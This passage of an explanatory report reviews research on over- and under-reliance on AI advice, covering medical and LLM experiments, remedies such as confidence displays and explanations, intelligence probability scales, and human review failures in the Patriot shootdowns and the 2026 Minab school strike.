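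The same study reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. These figures are probably much too high, because they count rounds in which the algorithm was right and the participant did not change their answer. The total number of rounds is about what one would expect if all the easier rounds with AI advice were included, so the count seems to include participants who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The study is therefore better evidence about over-reliance than about under-reliance.

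Older officers say that they are wary of AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that researchers can see which features change the ratings. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that officers' trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight. Overall, they doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a major power. In the Modern War Institute's edition of *Trust but verify*, Lushenko says that each officer rated nine scenarios, and he warns against sweeping generalisations. The surveys measured the trust officers reported but did not test how they acted on a recommendation.

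### Why people reject good advice

People sometimes abandon a useful system after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. A gunner who remembers a detector producing one absurd label may similarly ignore it, even if it is right more often than he is. Under-reliance can also kill people, for instance if an officer dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school.

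People's reliance also depends on the kind of question. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, compared advice on military ethical dilemmas from a robot and from a human. Many participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none reported following the robot blindly. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, were trying to remember a symbol, and they might reasonably expect a machine to excel at that. The robot may also have influenced some participants in the field study more than they realised.

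As early as 2001, a report for the US Army's research laboratory, *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues), noted that operators often use automated aids too little and also rely on them too much.

### Radiologists

Experience partly protects people against bad advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten X-rays and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

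| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave a wrong grade more than half the time in those cases. That group had only five people, so the exact figure is uncertain. It is also unclear how many of the errors the suggestions caused, because radiologists would have misjudged some of those X-rays without them.

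*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found under-reliance in the same profession. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, some of which came with an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet access to its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the estimates too little weight relative to their own judgment and treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

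The two results conflict less than they appear to. A doctor can easily accept a suggested grade as it stands, but has to combine a probability with other evidence. The same radiologist could also give too much weight to bad advice and too little to good advice, as Operator A does.

### Experiments with language models

A language model's fluent reasons might help people notice its mistakes or make those mistakes more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them diagnosed six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected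 only the three altered cases, those doctors must have scored more than 20 percentage points lower than the others on those cases. The training evidently did not prevent this, but the study had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar pattern in the general public. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People also became more confident after using it, even when it had misled them.

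Other experiments found that people gained little from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could use only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors probably disregarded good answers, but some may have asked poorer questions than the researchers, who wrote careful instructions for the test of GPT-4 alone.

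*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap among 1,298 people in Britain. Given a full description of a patient, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out important symptoms and sometimes did not adopt the model's correct suggestions. An intelligence analyst who leaves a key fact out of a question could also lose the benefit of an accurate model.

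These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models of that generation, which were much less capable than today's. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The total number of errors could still fall even if over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that users follow, rises. If a system is right 80 times in 100 and its users follow half of its wrong recommendations, they make 10 errors by following it. If a better system is right 98 times in 100 and they follow every wrong recommendation, they make 2. But they would no longer be catching any of its errors, so if its accuracy suddenly dropped, perhaps because of a new kind of camouflage, they would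 follow the additional wrong recommendations too.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The difference was small (0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) but unlikely to be due to chance.

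People and the AI together tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, which involved sorting pictures of birds by species, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

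One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are good at noticing when advice is wrong. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI, and will reject good advice about as readily as bad advice. This complicates the use of AI in targeting, because armies most want help with tasks that people do badly, such as finding a camouflaged launcher in thousands of images.

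However, the better of people alone and AI alone is a demanding standard. The combination in the hotel example was still 14 points more accurate than people alone, and an army that would otherwise use unaided analysts might gladly accept that improvement. The average also covers many tasks and ways of presenting advice, so a well-designed combination may still do better than either people or AI alone, as in the experiment with birds.

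### From experiments to operations

None of these experiments put trained operators under real threat. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for identifying threats, and recommend testing people with relevant expertise. Their figures of 58% and 67% are not estimates of how often a drone crew would defer to a bad recommendation. A crew would usually have more time, as well as colleagues and other sources to consult.

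Training might push reliance in either direction. The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, but Lee and See describe a 1996 study in which pilots relied on automation more than students did. The pilots may have had good reason, since pilots are used to automation that nearly always works. An army also can't simply reject recruits who seem too trusting. In another study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

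The effect of danger is equally hard to predict. In the aircraft experiment, people changed their answers about 3 or 4 percentage points more often when they had less time or more of the aircraft was hidden, which suggests greater reliance under pressure. But Horowitz and Kahn also cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. No experiment described here reproduces the combination of little time and high stakes that a soldier faces when fearing an attack.

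AI errors are also much more common in the laboratory than they should be in a system that an army has accepted. Recommendations were wrong about half the time in the aircraft and drone experiments and 30% of the time in the later mammograms. An operator whose detector is wrong once in 100 outputs gets less practice at spotting mistakes and may stop looking for them. The aircraft experiments could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answer. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the detector missed five hostile ones, and an operator who examined only the flagged vehicles would have missed them too.

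An army can measure reliance among its own operators, but ordinary records will rarely be enough. By the rule of three, testers need 29 wrong outputs, all of them caught, to support a claim that operators catch at least 90% of errors. If one output in 100 is wrong, testers will need about 2,900 outputs to get 29 errors, and someone must identify those errors. Testers can get an answer sooner by inserting wrong outputs into training exercises, although operators who expect such tests may check more carefully than they normally would.

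## What helps operators judge when to rely on a recommendation

Operators who follow right and wrong advice at about the same rate need a way to tell one from the other. Designers can show them the system's confidence or its reasons, ask for their own judgment first, train them on the system's known failures, or have the system withhold recommendations in unfamiliar conditions. Some of these remedies work in experiments, but they usually take extra time or lead people to reject more good advice.

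### Displayed confidence

A confidence score beside each recommendation should let people follow the system when the score is high and use their own judgment when it is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to predict whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw a confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

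People who saw the AI's confidence score chose its prediction more often when the score was above 80%. Those who did not see it relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence. Displaying the score therefore improved trust calibration, but it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final predictions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%. The AI was also more accurate than participants at every level of confidence, so when a low score led people to use their own judgment, they were relying on something even less accurate.

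A confidence display helps most when the operator has information that the system lacks. Suppose a detector identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, and half the days are foggy. An operator who always follows it will be right 77.5% of the time. If the operator has a thermal camera and can identify 80% of vehicles correctly in fog, following the detector only in clear weather raises accuracy to 87.5%. But if the operator is right only 50% of the time in fog, the same policy lowers accuracy to 72.5%.

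*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported a better result. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone. Everyone who received advice also saw the confidence score, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score.

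The scores in both experiments were well calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested miscalibrated scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants relied too much on an overconfident system and too little on an underconfident one. Helping them recognise the miscalibration reduced misuse, but it also made them distrust the system and reject more of its good advice. Correcting the score before operators see it is probably better than warning them that it is wrong.

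### Explanations

Even a faithful explanation may not help people decide whether to follow a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law-school admission test, with about 100 people in each group. Some participants saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI for the reviews, and a short written argument for the AI's answer for the test questions.

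None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence score alone. On beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with highlights and 89% without. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights chosen by a human expert did no better, so the quality of the AI's explanations was probably not the main problem.

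The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was sometimes wrong with high confidence, and these highlights did not appear then.

Other experiments also found little benefit from explanations. Zhang and colleagues showed nine people how much each fact had contributed to the AI's income prediction, and this did not affect when they followed it, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that AI advice made people slightly more confident in their decisions, and that adding explanations did not increase their confidence further.

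In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) describe five experiments in which an AI helped a total of 731 people solve mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when a maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. An explanation that points to a turret in an image could help in the same way, because the operator can check whether the turret is there. A list of the phone contacts that raised a person's risk score is much harder to check, since the operator may not know who those people are.

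### Judging first

Another remedy is to make people think about a case before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One group answered before seeing the recommendation and could then change their answer. A second had to click a button to see it, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

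When the AI was wrong, people who saw its recommendation and explanation from the start chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, and found the right one 8% of the time. In the three groups that had to think first, these figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so thinking first removed only part of the harm done by bad advice. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the result is not specific to judging first.

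Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with these methods and 56% without. People did much better when the AI was wrong, but the reported averages imply that they did somewhat worse when it was right, finding the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%.

The method raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right. As a rough guide, at those rates it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. But if a mistake after wrong advice did 9 times as much harm as a mistake after right advice, the method would be worth using whenever the AI was wrong more than about 3% of the time. An army might therefore use it for proposed strikes but not when analysts are only sorting images.

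Time also limits its use. Maven can reportedly generate 1,000 recommendations in an hour, and a 30-second wait for each would add more than eight hours.

### Practice with known failures

People can learn where a system fails if they see it fail and find out the right answer. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's rare failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The sample was small, but the result suggests that warning people about errors is less effective than letting them experience some during training.

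In most of the experiments with confidence displays and explanations, participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. Operators seldom get this feedback, so an army would have to provide it in training. It could show them past images whose contents somebody later verified, including some with fog or decoys, and ask them to predict when the detector would be wrong. If the exercises contained far more failures than real use, trainees might become too suspicious, so instructors should also tell them the real failure rate. Trainees would need new exercises whenever an update changed which kinds of images the detector gets wrong.

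The War on the Rocks article about the soldier and the 59% score proposes basic classes in statistics and psychology for soldiers. It also suggests giving units "application translators", officers or sergeants with some knowledge of computer science who would explain the software and pass users' complaints to its developers. The article, written by a pilot and a data engineer, offers no experimental evidence for this. The proposal is still sensible, because someone who knows the test record could tell an operator how accurate the detector is in current conditions, such as fog.

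### Withholding advice

A system can also abstain when its recommendation is likely to be wrong. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) developed software that decides, for each medical image, whether to accept an AI's diagnosis or leave the case to doctors. On past British breast-screening data, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and cut doctors' workload by 66%. These figures come from doctors' recorded opinions, so they assume that doctors would judge the remaining cases as they had before.

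*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption can fail. People classified wildlife-camera photographs that an AI had passed on to them. They were more accurate when the researchers told them that the AI had declined to decide but did not show them its prediction. An operator should therefore see a message such as "no assessment: snow", without the label the detector would have given. If the screen only omitted the yellow box, the operator might conclude that there was no vehicle.

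Withholding advice in bad weather or unfamiliar terrain leaves operators without it when they need it most, because those conditions make their own work harder too. Withholding advice also requires recognising unfamiliar conditions, which is easier with snow than with new camouflage.

### The length and wording of a language model's answer

Language models can express confidence in words as well as numbers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice questions were to be right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, for instance by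 adding that it was not sure, people's estimates came closer to its accuracy.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older systems. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. For an intelligence summary, this favours a short answer with links to the underlying reports over several paragraphs of fluent reasoning, provided analysts have time to open some of the links.

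Neither experiment involved intelligence analysts. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a paper from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, said it was still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty that such models express, or how this affects their trust and reliance.

### The fighter pilots' collision system

The best field example of trust in a military safety system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of direction or fainted under high acceleration. Auto-GCAS takes control just before such a crash, levels the wings, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. It was added through a software update, and pilots can switch it off. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a safety presentation, reports that pilots at first met it with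 "fierce resistance" even though it could save their lives.

Systems before Auto-GCAS only warned the pilot, who might ignore a false alarm or be unconscious. The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked avoiding a collision third among their principles, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, the designers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. Auto-GCAS waits until after that point but acts while the aircraft can still clear the ground.

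Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The most important reason the pilots gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests and had learned its manoeuvre in their own training. Two arrowheads on the cockpit display moved towards each other as the system was about to act, so pilots could anticipate the manoeuvre without understanding the system's calculations.

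The Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) across its F-16s in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found that, after the first year, pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism. Its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, contributed to their trust. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the higher figures may be more recent.

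This is good evidence that sceptical users can come to trust a system after seeing it perform well, but it comes mainly from interviews, and neither study reports how much trust rose. Pilots also got much better feedback than most operators of a target detector do. A pilot notices immediately when the aircraft pulls up for no reason, and a pilot saved by the system can tell the squadron.

Even deserved trust can create risks. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed the system would always save them, and that the arrowheads could help them fly closer to the ground. The field study also found that the arrowheads could change how pilots fly. The system could then improve safety less than tests suggested, because the tests assumed that pilots would fly as before.

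Experience may also help people distinguish between similar systems. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which pilots supervised four drones. One unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. If this holds in practice, an air force could withdraw a faulty drone without needing to rebuild pilots' trust in the others.

### Fixed words for probabilities

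Pilots can judge Auto-GCAS for themselves, but a minister who receives an intelligence report usually knows only how sure the analysts say they are. Intelligence services have tried to standardise the words analysts use to say this since Sherman Kent found how differently his CIA colleagues understood "serious possibility". The United States set its current scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2015, and Britain uses a similar one, the Probability Yardstick.

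| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

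Both systems separate likelihood from analytic confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. For example, analysts might judge that an attack is likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one untested source. The American directive forbids analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers could confuse "high confidence" with "high probability".

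The scales work only if readers know them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the American terms. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to the full table did not help substantially, presumably because few people opened it.

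Fixed terms also discard information. "Very likely" covers both 82% and 94%, so a reader cannot tell whether the estimate meets a 90% threshold. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) examined more than 888,000 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to a few broad categories made them less accurate, especially for the best forecasters. Analysts can give a range when a single number would look more precise than the evidence supports.

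### What senior British officials wanted to know

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to explain AI's uncertainty to senior officials. British intelligence bodies commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers consulted 30 analysts and officials through interviews and focus groups. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, using intelligence that came partly from an imaginary AI classifier.

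The officials scrutinised this intelligence much more than they usually scrutinise other sources. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified the cause, and before taking serious action they wanted other evidence that people could interpret. A few asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the model. The officials with technical expertise led the discussion, which left some of the others out. One official said that knowing so little about AI had made it hard to decide.

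Hughes and colleagues recommend giving everyone a plain assessment and making technical details available on request. They also propose short optional briefings before important decisions and formal accreditation of the AI systems. These measures might make officials more comfortable, but the exercise did not test whether the measures would improve their decisions. It had no comparison group, and the officials knew researchers were watching. Extra detail could also do harm by leading officials to give the AI more weight than other sources.

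The study calls the gradual simplification of technical information before it reaches a minister "dimensionality reduction". Analysts start with several details, such as error rates at different cutoffs and the origin of the training data. They reduce these to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating helps them choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write a statement of analytic confidence. Ministers need some simplification, but a single rating could hide how much worse a model performs in fog.

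### From the analyst to the minister

Suppose an image detector reports, with a score of 97%, that there are rocket launchers near a border. In past checks in the region, only 85% of outputs with that score were right. An analyst who sees only the score may write that launchers are "almost certainly" there, when the correct term would be "highly likely".

The minister wants to know whether an attack is coming. If the launchers are 85% likely to be there, and an attack would follow 55% of the time when they are and never when they aren't, the probability of an attack is 0.85 × 0.55, or about 47%. The analyst can then report that the launchers are highly likely to be there and that an attack is a realistic possibility. An editor who shortens this to one line might mistakenly apply "highly likely" to the attack.

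Other information can be lost even if the term is right. A one-page summary may leave out the analyst's note that confidence is low because the estimate depends entirely on one detector. If an allied service also reports the same detection, staff may count it twice and raise the estimate.

The minister then has to interpret the words "realistic possibility", perhaps without knowing the official range. A 47% chance of attack might justify moving air defences or sending another drone. It is far below a 90% threshold for striking the launchers first, but a minister who had read "highly likely" might think the threshold was nearly met.

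The report could keep most of the information in two sentences: "An attack is a realistic possibility (40–50%). This estimate rests mainly on one image detector, which has been right in 85% of similar cases."

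## Whether human approval makes an unreliable system acceptable

Armed forces often answer doubts about an AI system by promising that a person will approve every action. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process information quickly while humans made the final decision on what to attack, according to The New Indian Express. Human approval is reassuring only if the person who approves a strike would refuse it when the system is wrong.

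### The argument from human approval

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system sometimes makes mistakes.
2. A person reviews every output before anyone acts on it.
3. The reviewer catches the mistakes.
4. Therefore, the system and the reviewer together are acceptable.

An army can order its officers to review every output, but they can catch the systems' mistakes only if they have time, independent information, competence and the power to refuse approval.

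Reviewers need enough time to examine the evidence and ask for more if something looks odd. They also need some information from outside the system. An officer who checks a proposed target against the database the software used may find a copying error, but not an error in the database itself.

A competent reviewer knows both the subject and the system. Someone reviewing vehicle detections, for example, should know what a rocket launcher looks like from above and that the detector does badly in fog. In experiments, even people with this knowledge have often followed bad advice from computers.

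A reviewer who notices a mistake must also be able to stop the action. A junior lawyer may be formally allowed to object to a target but hesitate if the objection would delay an operation that a general wants to start that night.

The conclusion also holds only if reviewers miss few enough mistakes to be tolerable. Catching 80% of errors may be enough for sorting photographs but not for launching missiles.

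### Fifty errors in a thousand targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 5% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of those 50 errors, they remove most of the danger, but an army that struck every approved target would still hit 10 wrong ones, or 1% of those proposed.

The 80% figure may come from exercises in which reviewers had good information of their own. Reviewers will probably miss errors that come from a faulty record they also use. The table assumes that they miss all of these errors and catch 80% of the rest.

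| Errors from shared data | Other errors | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 32 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 20 | 16 | 34 | 3.4% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |

Extra reviewers do not solve this problem. If three reviewers check each target in turn, and each catches 80% of the errors that reach them, fewer than one of 50 errors should remain. But if 30 of the errors come from a record that all three consult, all three will miss those 30. Commanders may even be more confident in the affected targets because a third reviewer approved them.

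Time is easier to provide. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 person-hours, which is one ten-hour day for 50 people. If only five people are available that day, each target gets three minutes. The army could also divide the 500 hours unevenly, spending two hours on each of the 200 targets with the oldest records and seven and a half minutes on each of the other 800.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

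The Patriot air-defence system classifies approaching objects by radar and can either fire automatically or leave the decision to its crew. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, and official bodies later published findings about them.

On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were too broad for the threats Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not reply to the battery's signals. The battery crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited what they knew about other aircraft in the area. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their training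 had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The crew had the power to hold fire, but they had little time or independent information, and they believed a missile was coming for them. A rule requiring human approval probably would not have helped, since a human did approve the launch. Narrower criteria, a working link to headquarters and better training could all have helped, but they had to be in place before the aircraft appeared on the screen.

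On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The officer apparently did not intend them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to launch. People can therefore approve a launch without realising it.

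The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended that operators be more involved. It also counted nine ballistic missile engagements in a period when friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken only one in 4,500 of those flights for a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones.

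More human involvement can also be dangerous, because a crew that waits for confirmation may die if the missile is real. When there is only a minute to decide, whether the system is acceptable depends mostly on work done earlier.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military used AI more in the war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. The Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data, was central to planning the strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

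The exact role of language models is less clear. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed that the military used Claude in the attack, but the Pentagon has not said how. Livingstone reports that Claude ranked targets by importance inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a more limited role, scanning and summarising documents. If Livingstone is right, a military lawyer might have begun a review by reading an argument for the strike, which is a poor starting point for an independent check.

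### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The death tolls below come from Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times.

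| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| UN communication, July 2026 | at least 168 | not stated |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 | 123 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |

The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, so some reports may have confused the two. The UN communication did not present 168 as a final count.

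The strongest public evidence is that the wall between the school and the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had stood for years, and that a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and play markings. The UN mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission is not a court, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

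Most of what the public knows about decisions inside the Pentagon comes from anonymous officials. According to those who spoke to Bloomberg, the military's main target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a tool not connected to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and that its automated replacement is years late.

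Staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The target then went through further human review, which normally involves imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. This resembles the example of three reviewers who all consult the same faulty record.

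Bloomberg's sources also said that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a different account from CNN, whose three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings that records needed checking, but that commanders had set the warnings aside to move faster. Analysts had updated records of mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving many fixed sites unchecked.

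Both accounts could be true if the people who saw the warnings were not the people relying on Maven, but they would call for different remedies. Staff who never saw a warning would have needed better information, while commanders who saw one and continued would have needed a stronger reason to stop.

Other checks were missing or uncertain. Centcom had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. At 30 minutes per target, ten people working ten hours a day could have reviewed 1,000 targets in five days, whereas one person would have needed 50 days. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether a review of this site would have identified the school. The Decoder adds that it is unclear whether Centcom used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

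### Human error or AI error

Albergotti reported in March 2026 that people were to blame for the strike. His sources, who included former military officials, said human analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. He argued that AI probably would not have made that mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

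The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry in September also blamed outdated intelligence, but they listed excessive reliance on AI as another cause. The two accounts are compatible, since people had left the record out of date and the software helped turn many records into a target list faster than before. Neither account describes Maven misreading a picture of the school or ordering the attack, so tests of how accurately it detects vehicles would have revealed little about this kind of failure.

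EconoTimes reports that retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human decision based on the old record would not have protected the children.

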